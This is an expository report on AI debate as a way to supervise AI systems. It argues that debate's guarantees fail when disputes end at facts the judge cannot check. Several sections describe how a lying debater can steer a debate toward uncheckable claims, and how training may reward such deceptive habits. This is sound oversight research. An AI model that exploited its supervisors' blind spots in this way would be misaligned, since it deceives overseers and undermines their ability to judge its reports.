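# Unverifiable Factual Claims in AI Debate

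## How AI debate works and where it comes to rest

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a judge, a human or a weaker AI model, who decides only which system wins. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Proponents hope that after many such contests both systems learn to give true answers, because true answers are easier to defend. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate*.

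In AI debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by covering for the other. Neither has to lie, and both may start with the same answer. After training, developers can use the answer without running the debate.

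The method depends on Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They write that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. Their first illustration is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of every destination's merits. The debaters follow a single line of argument until one of them has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. If both are strong players, that line is evidence about all the lines they could have taken. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell a good move from a bad one but can count the score at the end.

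### Counting primes up to 20

The same paper makes this narrowing precise with an example from arithmetic, shown here with small numbers. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 20. The answer is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The judge can add and test whether any one number is prime, but doesn't have time to test all twenty.

Alice says there are nine. The rules then require her to say how many of the nine lie between 1 and 10 and how many between 11 and 20. Her two figures must add up to nine, or the judge can catch her just by adding them. Since the real figures add up to eight, at least one of hers is false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice must then split that range in the same way, and the process repeats with smaller and smaller ranges.

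| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9 | 8 | 4 in 1–10, 5 in 11–20 | 11–20 |
| 11–20 | 5 | 4 | 3 in 11–15, 2 in 16–20 | 11–15 |
| 11–15 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 11–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

Four challenges, each cutting the range roughly in half, have reduced a dispute over twenty numbers to a dispute over whether 15 is prime. The judge can settle that without seeing the column of true counts, by dividing 15 by 3, and Alice loses. She could have put her extra prime at another number, such as 12 or 20, but the challenges would have led the judge there instead. Doubling the range adds only one more challenge, so twenty numbers need at most five and a million need at most twenty.

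Now suppose Alice says eight and splits every range truthfully. Bob can still challenge her, but every path he can choose ends at a number she is right about. If he steers the dispute to 13 and denies that it is prime, the judge tests 13 and Bob loses.

The claim that 15 is prime is the *leaf claim* of the first debate, meaning the last and smallest claim, which the judge must settle without further argument. The name comes from picturing all possible debates on a question as a tree, with the question at the root and every possible challenge as a branch. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, described a debate in an interview with Filan (2021) as taking one path down the tree "until you get to something that is human checkable". More precisely, a *checkable claim* is one that the judge can settle correctly from their own knowledge, by a short calculation, or from a source that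 cannot lie. The claim that 15 is prime is both a leaf claim and a checkable one, but a leaf claim need not be checkable.

Two further terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that studies how a weak but honest verifier can question powerful provers it cannot trust. A debate has *completeness* if a true answer wins whenever its defender argues well, whatever the opponent does. It has *soundness* if a false answer loses whenever the opponent argues well, whatever its defender says. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines both with probabilities. An honest defender of a true answer must win with probability at least *c*, which is above one half. The defender of a false answer may win against an honest opponent with probability at most *s*, which is below one half. In the game of primes, *c* is 1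 and *s* is 0.

The proviso about the opponent matters. If Bob had challenged the range from 1 to 10 in the first round, Alice would have been defending a true figure, and she would have won the debate with a false total. This is why Barnes told Filan that a win in a single transcript is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser was playing reasonably.

### An unseen coin

Twenty numbered coins on the floor of a closed room now replace the twenty numbers. Both debaters have looked inside, but the judge has not and cannot. Coins 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 show heads, and the question is how many heads there are.

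Alice says nine, and the debate follows the same steps as in the table above. Bob finds the false half each time, and after four challenges they disagree only about coin 15, which Alice says landed heads and Bob says landed tails.

Bob is right, but this time he has no division to offer. The halving worked as designed, but it ended at a claim the judge cannot settle. If Alice's count of eight had been the honest one, Bob could have steered the dispute to coin 13 and denied that it showed heads, and the judge would have been just as stuck. Soundness and completeness both relied on the judge being able to look at the disputed coin at the end. When the judge has nothing else to go on, the debaters' arguments provably cannot replace that check.

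Irving and colleagues noticed this at the outset. For questions with too much material for any judge to take in, such as a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky or the entire internet, they propose letting the debaters reveal small pieces, perhaps part of a web page or a patch of the photograph. "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie," they write, using the coin as their example, since nobody can usefully debate heads or tails if the coin stays hidden. This condition applies to the whole method, though they state it in a single sentence within a list of refinements.

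Small claims tend to look checkable, so it is easy to overlook the ones that are not. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's web summary of the paper, the debaters move through "simpler and simpler factual disputes" until they reach one simple enough for direct judging. This works for prime numbers, because a smaller range is easier to check. But a claim about one coin is already about as simple as a claim can be, and the judge still cannot decide it. Even the holiday debate ends on a factual claim, that a passport takes two weeks, and the judge has only Bob's word for it unless they can look up the passport office's waiting times.

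In later theory, debates still end in the same place. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which the two sides trace a path through a logic circuit, gate by gate, down to a single bit of the input, which the judge then checks against the input. The paper proves that for a very large class of problems the judge needs to inspect only a handful of bits, a number that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. This saves the judge a great deal of time, but it assumes that the judge can read those bits.

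Ordinary research questions do not always meet that condition. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims, Bob picks one to pursue, and after a set number of rounds a human evaluates the remaining sub-claim. In the paper's running example, an AI system doing quantitative social science, a leaf claim might be that a particular published paper is correct and supports the conclusion at issue. A judge can read that paper to see what it supports, but would have much more trouble checking whether the researchers really collected the data they report, as with a coin in a closed room.

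Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the argument that a developer might one day make for the safety of a system trained by debate. One of the argument's key explicit assumptions is that human judgements at the leaves mostly reward correct answers, and they expect this to be among the hardest parts to establish. The errors they discuss are mainly biases and failures of reasoning. A missing fact is a different problem, because even a careful and unbiased judge cannot see the coin.

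### What the judge is missing

A judge may be unable to settle a question for quite different reasons, and discussions of debate often run them together.

Sometimes the judge could check a claim but lacks the time. A tenant who receives a landlord's yearly statement with four hundred entries can add them up, but not in one evening. If two accountants dispute the total, they can narrow their disagreement to a single entry, and the tenant can compare that entry with the invoice. The prime-counting game has the same form. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that research on debate has largely studied judges like this, who are short of computing resources.

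In other cases the judge has every relevant fact and still cannot follow the reasoning. For example, when two grandmasters disagree over whether White is winning, an onlooker who knows the rules can see every piece on the board but cannot tell who is right. This is a *reasoning gap*, in which the debaters can work out from shared facts what the judge cannot. Debate may help here, because the grandmasters can play the position out and the onlooker can recognise checkmate. Irving and colleagues hope for something similar in mathematics, where a judge who doesn't know the technical terms in a proof might still see that one line follows from earlier ones. They admit that this suggestion will leave readers uneasy, since much expert reasoning does not break into steps that anyone can check mechanically. AI systems may produce a lot of such reasoning. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*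 (2026) lists arguments that humans cannot evaluate among the hazards of handing safety research to AI.

The judge may also face an *information gap*, meaning that the debaters have facts that the judge lacks. For example, two drivers collide at a crossroads, each says that the other ran a red light, and there was no camera or bystander. The insurance clerk who must decide may reason better than either driver and have all week, but neither advantage helps. Each driver's statement about the light is an *unverifiable assertion*, a factual claim that the debaters can know to be true or false but that the judge cannot check. The rest of this report is about such claims and what happens to a debate that ends on one.

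Early debate researchers deliberately set such claims aside. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in 2019 with physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. They wanted questions that debaters could answer by understanding the problem, and avoided those that only observation could settle. One puzzle, about the odd behaviour of a slinky spring, gave them trouble because videos showed clearly what happens but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation of why. They wrote that they neither expected nor required debate to work when a debater can offer empirical evidence but no explanation.

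Experimenters have often given debaters information that the judge lacks, as a substitute for better reasoning. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, when most AI systems were weaker than people, as a way to imitate a debater cleverer than the judge. In their own trial, the debaters saw an image hidden from the judge and could reveal only genuine pixels from it. Later researchers have worried that the substitute is too narrow. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which gave debaters a text that the judge could not read in full, cautions that its results may not carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning and persuasion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that hiding information leaves the judge's own reasoning intact, whereas future AI systems will probably also reason and persuade better than their judges. Carro,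 Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore give their debaters no privileged access to the answers and rely on a difference in general ability.

Those are fair criticisms of hidden information as a model of superior intelligence, but they leave open a difficulty in the opposite direction. A debater who can show a genuine pixel or an authentic quotation makes part of the hidden material checkable, while the drivers at the crossroads have no such evidence to show.

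Whether a claim can be checked also depends on the judge's circumstances. The judge could check the colour of the light if there were a traffic camera, but couldn't check the tenant's last entry if the invoice were lost. Barnes described an awkward in-between case to Filan, in which a model might defend an answer by saying that a rule of thumb had worked on all the data it saw in training. Someone could in principle go through the data to check, but in practice no judge can do that every time the question comes up, so the judge has to rely on the model's word.

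An AI system may have read documents, run code or handled records that its supervisor never saw, and some of what it reports will be based on them. Barnes called it "kind of a scary position" to face a model with such an information advantage. If debate rewards whichever unverifiable assertion sounds better, training meant to make a model share what it knows could instead teach it to exploit that advantage.

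## Why the guarantee fails when the judge cannot check a fact

The hope that honesty wins an AI debate rests partly on a theorem. Irving and colleagues proved that two perfect debaters, arguing before a judge of modest abilities, can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. One example is finding out which side can force a win in a turn-limited game of Go. The theorem is correct, but its proof assumes that the judge gets the last question right.

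### The proof and the line that matters

For the proof, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, H. It reads the question q and everything the debaters have said, and returns yes or no within a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time). Alice argues for yes, Bob argues for no, and they take turns. A standard result in complexity theory lets anyone rewrite a PSPACE problem so that its answer is yes exactly when this line is true:

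∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on to the end, where H returns yes. The question has become a game, and its answer is yes if Alice has a winning strategy, meaning that she can win whatever Bob does.

Longer debates let the judge, H, solve harder problems. With no statements, H can solve only problems it can compute quickly. One statement from Alice adds problems whose solutions H can check quickly, such as sudoku. A reply from Bob extends this to the next level of difficulty, and if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the limit is PSPACE.

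To find out who wins, one works backwards from the ends of all possible debates, a method called backward induction:

1. Beside every finished debate, write the verdict that H gives.
2. Go back one move. If it was Alice's turn, write yes if at least one of her options leads to a yes. If it was Bob's turn, write yes only if all of his options do.
3. Repeat until you reach the opening question. The word you write there is the answer, and perfect players will arrive at it.

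The judge's competence enters at step 1 and nowhere else. Steps 2 and 3 carry the verdicts up the tree, right or wrong.

Suppose a fire chief wants to know whether a burning building has a door behind which every corridor is clear. Alice says yes and must name a door. Bob then names a corridor behind it, and the chief checks that one corridor on a camera. Alice wins if it is clear, and Bob wins if it is blocked. The east door leads to corridor 1, which is clear, and corridor 2, which is blocked. The west door leads to corridors 3 and 4, which are both clear. Alice would lose if she named the east door, because Bob could name corridor 2, but she can win by naming the west door, so the debate correctly answers yes.

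Now suppose the camera in corridor 4 fails. Alice names the west door, and Bob names corridor 4 and says it is blocked. If the chief believes him, the verdict on corridor 4, at the bottom of the tree, changes from yes to no. This changes the verdict on the west door to no, and the answer to the whole question as well. Both debaters have still played perfectly, but perfect play only gives the answer that follows from the chief's verdicts. That answer is guaranteed to be right only if the verdicts are true.

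In the theorem, H never encounters a fact it cannot check, because everything it could need is in the question or in the debaters' statements. For example, deciding whether 15 is prime requires no outside facts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues specify what the judge must be able to access. Their judge reads only a few bits in any one debate, but they observe that if the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge's rule must too, so the judge must be able to read whichever bits the debaters choose.

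### The same game in two worlds

The fire chief made a poor choice by believing Bob, but a short argument shows that a better rule for weighing what the debaters say would not solve the problem.

Suppose a debate has come down to a fact F, which is that coin 15 in the closed room shows heads. Alice defends F and Bob denies it, and both have seen the coin. The judge can use any rule to turn what they say into a verdict, such as favouring the calmer speaker, looking for contradictions, calculating probabilities or picking at random.

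The coin shows heads in one possible world and tails in another, and everything the judge can observe is the same in both. Alice and Bob can each make the same statements in either world. The same exchange of statements also leads to the same verdict, since the verdict depends only on the statements. The debaters therefore face the same game in both worlds.

A finite zero-sum game has a single value *v*, which here is the chance of winning that Alice can secure for herself and that Bob can hold her to. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses this property in its general mathematical model of debate, where every equilibrium gives the same expected result. The game is the same whether Alice is telling the truth or lying, so if both sides play optimally, she wins with probability *v* in both cases.

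The guarantee cannot hold because Alice wins with the same probability, *v*, whether she is honest or lying. Completeness requires an honest Alice to win with probability above one half, and soundness requires a lying Alice to win with probability below one half, so *v* would have to be both above and below one half.

The judge may still know something about coins in general. Let *p* be the judge's prior, the probability that F is true before anyone has spoken. The judge is right if F is true and Alice wins, or if F is false and Bob wins, which happens with probability

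*p* × *v* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*).

For a fair coin, *p* is 0.5 and the sum is 0.5 for every value of *v*, so the judge does no better than guessing.

For a bent coin that lands heads seven times in ten, *p* is 0.7 and the sum is 0.3 + 0.4*v*. This is at most 0.7, when *v* is 1 and Alice always wins. If a hundred closed rooms each hold one such coin, with 70 showing heads and 30 showing tails, a judge who ignores the debates and always says heads is right in 70 rooms. No rule for judging the debates does better on average. A judge whose rule lets each side win half the time is right in 35 of the heads rooms and 15 of the tails rooms, or 50 in total. A judge who tries to be fair by siding with heads in 70% of the debates is right in 49 heads rooms and 9 tails rooms, or 58 in total.

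The judge is right 70 per cent of the time, but all the errors fall in the 30 rooms where the coin landed tails, the less likely result. An honest debater who reports tails loses every time, even though these are the rooms where a report from someone who has seen the coin would have been most useful.

Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and to accept any claim on which both agreed. This shortens a debate, since the two sides need to argue only about what they dispute, but it does not help the judge at coin 15. There, the judge knows that exactly one debater is lying but cannot tell which.

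The argument above assigns each debater a side, but in the original game both may choose the true answer. The argument allows for this, but gives them no reason to do it. Two debaters who always report what the coin shows earn no more in total than two who always report the opposite. If the judge leans towards heads, each debater does better by saying heads regardless of what they saw. If training in this setting produces honest debaters, something other than the debate game made them honest.

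### What the argument assumes

The result is only as strong as its premises. There are five, and a remedy has to break at least one of them.

- The debaters have no hard evidence, meaning a message that a debater can send only if what it shows is true. A photograph of coin 15 that nobody could fake would give Bob something to show in the tails world that he does not have in the heads world.
- The judge has no outside clue. Nothing else that the judge can observe before handing out the reward depends on which way the coin fell. A window would break this premise, and so would a trustworthy third person who had been in the room.
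- Lying is free. A false statement costs its speaker no more than a true one, either now or later. If somebody opened the room one time in fifty and fined the liar heavily enough, Alice would have a reason to be honest the other forty-nine times.
- The liar is informed and able. Alice knows enough about the room, and is quick enough, to say anything that an honest witness in her place would say. A clumsy liar who contradicts herself under questioning gives the judge something to go on.
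- The debaters' interests are purely opposed, and each cares only about winning. If Alice also gained when the judge reached the right answer, the two worlds would no longer offer her the same rewards.

Economists have studied opposing experts with and without such proof. Complexity theorists often supply the missing fact through an oracle, a black box that answers each query in a single step.

Kovařík and Carey's results show how much the first two premises matter. In their model, the world is a long list of features, all visible to the debaters, and the judge can inspect any single feature at the end. They leave lying out of the analysis because, they argue, an opponent can point out a lie and the judge can test it and penalise the liar, so lying about a feature never helps a debater. Under these assumptions, they prove that debate leads to the truth whenever one debater has enough turns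 to reveal every feature the answer depends on. Both the proof and the decision to ignore lying require a judge who can inspect any disputed feature, and in the closed-room case the judge cannot do so.

### A judge who is right about 99 claims in 100

Even if only one claim in a hundred is uncheckable, the judge will not necessarily be right almost all the time.

Suppose there are a thousand coins, of which 500 show heads. The judge can see 990 of them on a table but not the other ten, which are in the closed room and show five heads and five tails. Alice claims that 501 coins show heads. As in the game of primes, the debaters halve the disputed range until one coin is left, which takes at most ten challenges.

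Alice's total is one too high, so she has to claim that a coin showing tails shows heads, but she can choose which coin. She would lose the debate if she chose one on the table, so she chooses one in the closed room, where the judge cannot check it. Bob is honest and correctly follows the false count down through the halves, which leads him to that coin. Alice is also at risk when she tells the truth. If she says 500, a lying Bob can steer the debate towards a coin in the closed room that shows heads and claim it shows tails.

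When both debaters are strong, the dispute always ends at a coin in the closed room, which the judge cannot see. The judge can therefore settle none of the claims that matter in these debates, even though a test on randomly drawn coins would find that the judge could settle 99% of them. If the hidden coins seem equally likely to show heads or tails, the verdict is right half the time.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the general problem. It assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, then considers whether that means the questions people normally receive or the ones trained debaters bring to them at the leaves of a debate. These two sets may be very different, and most of the debaters' questions could fall within the small fraction that people get wrong. A judge's score on a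 sample of ordinary questions is therefore little guide to how the judge will do on the debaters' questions. The developer can at least see what those questions are by looking at where trained debaters take their disputes.

Debaters don't have to plan any of this. If ending a dispute on an uncheckable claim wins more often, training will reward whatever habits lead there. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* similarly warns that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI allowed for a version of this problem in their 2019 experiments with people. To be conservative, they let the dishonest player choose which disputed claim the debate would pursue.

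How much harm ten hidden coins can do depends on the question. Alice can inflate the count by at most five, because only five of the hidden coins show tails. If the true number of heads is 600 and the question is whether more than half of the thousand coins show heads, the hidden coins cannot change the answer. But if the question is whether the number of heads is odd, a single hidden coin can change it. Kovařík and Carey analyse this kind of question with debaters who can reveal only true values. Even then, a judge who starts with no leaning either way still puts the chances at one half after seeing every relevant value but one. A debater who benefits from the doubt only has to withhold the last value.

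The institute's researchers suggest a rule to make debates sensitive to this difference. Alice tries to establish a claim, and Bob may overrule the human's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. With unlimited debaters, Alice then wins only if she has an argument that survives any errors of that size. With ε at 1%, she could still show that 600 coins out of a thousand are a majority, but not whether their number is odd or even. A commenter on the post objects that the questions relevant to a particular dispute may be a tiny share of all questions, so Bob could overrule every one of them. He certainly could if the original question is about a single coin.

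One could choose the leaf at random instead of letting the debaters choose it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses random checks when one AI system defends a claim and a person reviews it. Under its rule, a passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing, whatever the system says in its defence. Suppose a claim consists of a thousand requirements, one of which is false, and the reviewer checks them without error. A random check then misses the false one with probability 0.999. Each pass multiplies a running score by 1/0.999, and the reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 20, which limits the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%. Reaching that score takes 2,995 checks, about three times as many as checking every requirement once.

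Debate takes ten steps because a debater who knows where the error is can choose the path that leads to it. The same freedom lets a liar lead the debate to a claim the judge cannot check. Random checks would not help the judge there either. If the false requirement is one that nobody can check, a false claim passes with probability 1, so each pass multiplies the score by 1 and leaves it unchanged.

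### Accept, reject, guess or draw

A judge who reaches a claim they cannot check still needs a rule for handling it. The table applies four obvious rules to the hundred rooms with bent coins, where Alice claims heads in every room and is right in 70.

| Judge's rule for an uncheckable claim | Completeness: does a true claim win? | Soundness: does a false claim lose? | Result in the hundred rooms |
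|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it | Yes | No | 70 right, 30 wrong |
| Reject it | No | Yes | 30 right, 70 wrong |
| Follow the prior | Only if it seemed likely | Only if it seemed unlikely | 70 right, 30 wrong |
| Declare a draw | No, it draws | No, it draws | 100 undecided |

In terms of the earlier argument, the judge who accepts the claim sets *v* to 1, and the judge who rejects it sets *v* to 0. The judge who follows the prior sets *v* to 1 or 0 depending on how plausible the claim sounds. A draw that gives each debater half the reward has the same effect on their incentives as setting *v* to one half. All four rules give Alice the same result whether she is honest or lying, so choosing between them means choosing which errors to tolerate.

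Accepting claims the judge cannot check is the worst rule for safety, because a liar can support any false answer with an invented fact. People who worry about deception usually prefer to reject such claims, and this rule appears in practice. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concerns training in which an AI model's verdicts supply the reward. Under one of its prompts for judging a mathematics debate, Alice, a debater, may use standard undergraduate results without proof. If she relies on an advanced theorem, paper or blog post without proving the result in full, the judge must mark her solution incorrect. The stated reason is that she might cite results that do not exist, and nobody in the debate has a search engine.

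This rules out some of Alice's correct solutions, namely those that cite a real theorem without proving it. In mathematics she can, at least in principle, replace the citation with a written proof that the judge can follow. A witness to a coin toss has no equivalent proof to give the judge.

Zhang and colleagues also have the reviewer reject a claim by default if the rounds run out before enough checks have passed. Their analysis shows that this can lead to the rejection of true claims even when they are checkable, because a true claim has to survive every round and can fail if the AI system answers badly or the reviewer makes a mistake. If each of them performs properly 98% of the time, independently of the other, a review of ten checks is guaranteed to accept a true claim only about 67% of the time. With an uncheckable claim, the score never changes, so the reviewer rejects the claim whether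 it is true or false.

Rejecting uncheckable claims also protects the judge only if it is clear what happens after a rejection. Suppose an AI system reports a crack inside a sealed beam of a bridge, and nobody else can inspect the beam. If the judge rejects the report as uncheckable, the bridge stays open. If the system instead reports that the beam is sound and the judge rejects that, the bridge closes. In a debate between two opposing answers, rejecting one makes the other win. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which side has the burden of proof, preferably based on which mistake would be more harmful.

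Following the prior gives the judge the best average result in the hundred rooms, but that average no longer holds when a liar can choose which coin to debate. If Alice has ten hidden coins to choose from, she will pick one where the truth is surprising and her lie sounds likely. The judge's prior may be accurate over all ten coins but wrong about nearly every coin that comes up in a debate.

Declaring a draw is honest when the judge cannot check the deciding fact, and Kovařík and Carey list it among the possible extensions of their model, as an option to ignore suspicious or uninformative debates. But a debater who is about to lose can steer the debate toward such a fact and still get half the reward. Irving and colleagues saw a similar danger in letting debaters plead ignorance. They want the judge to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if the debater can also defend the admission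 against an opponent, because debate becomes useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything. They add that developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but might not notice if they did so too rarely.

### Whether a bigger argument would help

On a more hopeful view, a claim that looks uncheckable may have consequences that the judge can check, and a long enough argument could connect the claim to them. Marius Hobbhahn and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, disagreed about this in 2022.

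Hobbhahn argued that debate works only if the disputed idea breaks down into parts that the judge can verify in a reasonable time. He imagined travelling back to 1800 and trying to convince someone that he had played the video game Fortnite that day, while an equally knowledgeable opponent argued that he had not. He would first have to show that electricity, computers and the internet exist, and he doubted that a person in 1800 could verify any of them.

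Shah replied that the judge doesn't need to understand computers. It is enough that a tree of arguments exists that supports the claim using what the person of 1800 already knows or can easily verify. The tree is never written out in full, and could have 2^1000 nodes, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The debate would end on a narrow claim, such as that two balloons rubbed on hair will push each other slightly apart. The judge tests this to decide the winner, and can put some trust in the rest of the tree because an equally capable opponent did not challenge it. Hobbhahn found this largely convincing and revised his objections.

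Shah seems to be right about knowledge that people can derive. Electricity behaves the same way in every century, so a judge in 1800 could observe some of its effects at home. Shah made a similar point in another exchange, about an inventor whose box supposedly produces endless electricity. Debaters could break down the claim that such machines are impossible until they disagree about the outcome of one experiment, which the judge can then carry out. This works for laws of nature because anyone can test them again.

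The traveller also says that he played the game *today*. Even if the person of 1800 comes to accept electricity, computers and Fortnite, the traveller may have spent the day fishing. Hobbhahn noticed that there were two things to prove, that playing was possible and that the traveller had plausibly done it. Shah answered that the opponent must choose the weaker one to attack and cannot attack the other later. A sensible opponent will not dispute electricity and will instead say that the traveller went fishing.

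The size of the tree no longer matters at that point. Every argument that concludes he played today must rest on some claim that would be false if he had gone fishing. If nothing the judge can check would differ between the two cases, the judge cannot verify any of those claims, and the debate is the same game in both cases. A larger tree gives the debaters more to say, but they can say all of it in either case. Shah's reply was conditional on a tree that rests on what the judge knows or can verify, and no such tree exists for this fact.

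Debate can handle some historical claims, not only scientific ones, because many single events leave traces. If a ship sank in the bay, for example, the judge can inspect the wreck. A trace is useful as evidence only if it would have been different had the fact been different. The traveller's case would be much stronger if he had brought a device that recorded when he played, and if the judge had reason to think he could not have altered the record.

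Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* distinguishes knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by generalising from data. It describes the original hope that debate could reward the correct answer whenever there is an argument for it, however large, in which a human can understand each step. Barnes and Christiano came to think this too optimistic even when such an argument exists, because a debater with limited computing power may be unable to find the flaw in a long false argument. They also believe that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to give an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

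A model that has read a million hospital records might report that a certain drug harms patients with a rare condition. It may be correct, and it may be relying on a pattern spread over thousands of those records. If the judge can open the records, the debaters can narrow a dispute about the count to a single patient, and the judge can read that patient's file. If the hospital has deleted the records and no other data bear on the question, the judge can rely only on what the debaters say the records contained.

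## What complexity theory proves when facts come from an oracle

When a proof needs an outside fact, complexity theorists get it from an *oracle*, a black box that answers each query in one step. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an oracle mainly to represent human judgement, but it can also represent search results, camera or sensor readings, and the output of other software. The twenty coins in the closed room also form a small oracle, which takes a number from 1 to 20 and returns heads or tails.

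A theorem *relativises* if it remains true when every party, including the judge, can consult the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. Such results therefore describe a judge who can consult the oracle, though perhaps only once. They establish how few queries are enough, and they don't apply to a judge who can't make any.

Debate researchers care about this property because a human judge is also a black box. We can ask a person questions, but nobody can write the person down as a circuit. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team for the view that a result about interactive proofs matters for AI safety only if it relativises.

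### Why algebra cannot open a black box

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, citing work from 1994, point out that two of the best-known theorems about weak judges and powerful provers become false once the computation may call an oracle. The first is IP = PSPACE, which means that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem, without an opponent to keep the prover honest. The second, the PCP theorem, concerns problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A prover can rewrite such a solution so that a judge who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of noticing an error. An oracle whose answers come from coin tosses makes IP = PSPACE false with probability one.

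A small example shows where the proof breaks. Suppose a prover claims that two of the four settings of x and y make the statement "x and y" true, when really only one does. Writing true as 1 and false as 0 turns "and" into multiplication, so the claim is that xy adds up to 2 over the four settings. The judge works with remainders after division by 101 and proceeds as follows:

1. The judge asks for a formula in x alone, with the two values of y already added up. The true formula is x. The prover needs values at 0 and 1 that add up to 2, and so sends 2x.
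2. The judge picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and sets x to it. The prover is now committed to the value 10, while the true value is 5. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula agrees with the true one at no more than one of the 101 numbers.
3. The judge asks for a formula in y, with x fixed at 5. The true formula is 5y, but the prover has to reach a total of 10 and sends 10y. The judge picks 7 for y, which commits the prover to 70.
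4. The judge multiplies 5 by 7, gets 35 and rejects the claim.

With a hundred variables the full table would have 2^100 rows, and the judge would still need only about a hundred rounds.

The last step works because multiplication is defined for 5 and 7, even though x and y started out as true or false. If the statement is instead "x is true and coin y shows heads", where the closed room holds two coins numbered 0 and 1, the judge ends up needing the value of coin 7, which doesn't exist. The judge could draw a straight line through the values of coins 0 and 1 and read off its height at 7, but that requires looking at both coins. If the labels are twenty-bit strings, the room holds over a million coins, and the value at a random point generally depends on all of them.

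The PSPACE theorem for debate has no such step. Its proof works backwards from the judge's verdicts and doesn't depend on how the judge reached them, so it still holds if the judge consults an oracle at the end of the debate. Adding a competing prover recovers what a single prover loses, but only if the judge can get an answer from the oracle.

### One transcript, one objection, one query

The original theorem gave both debaters unlimited computing power. Doubly-efficient debate removes that assumption. The honest debater does only slightly more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge does far less. In its simplest form the protocol has three moves:

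1. Alice writes out every step of the computation, including the answer she expects from the oracle wherever the computation calls it.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else, with at most one query to the oracle.

If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her steps must be false, and an honest Bob can name one. If every step is true, any step Bob names will pass. For a computation of T steps, the debaters' work grows roughly as T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant.

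Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. If Alice leaves a study out and Bob objects, human raters can check that study for a flaw. They could also confirm that an article reports six weeks of caffeine pills, but they couldn't tell from the article whether the students swallowed them.

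The theory leaves out any information gap between the debaters and the judge, because they all query the same oracle. A debater's query represents a trained model predicting what a person would answer, while the judge's query represents asking an actual person. The debaters, Alice and Bob, may know far better than the judge how a long computation comes out, but they know no fact that the judge couldn't get by asking the oracle.

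Suppose Alice's transcript has a thousand steps and the only false one is step 640, "coin 15 shows heads". Bob points to that step. If the oracle returns "tails", Alice loses. If it returns "heads", she wins with a false answer. If it returns nothing, there is no verdict. The third case can't occur in the theorems, because an oracle by definition always answers. The second can, but the theorems count Alice's answer as correct, because they define the correct answer as whatever the computation would output using the oracle's answers. So when the oracle wrongly returns "heads", the theorem still holds, but the answer it guarantees is wrong.

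Human judgements vary, so a second version of the protocol allows random answers. Alice states a probability at each step, such as a three-in-four chance that a rater will call a given study flawed. To draw the step's outcome, each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop the whole-number part, so that neither controls the result. If Bob disputes one of Alice's probabilities, the judge queries the oracle many times and compares the average with her figure. An honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5.

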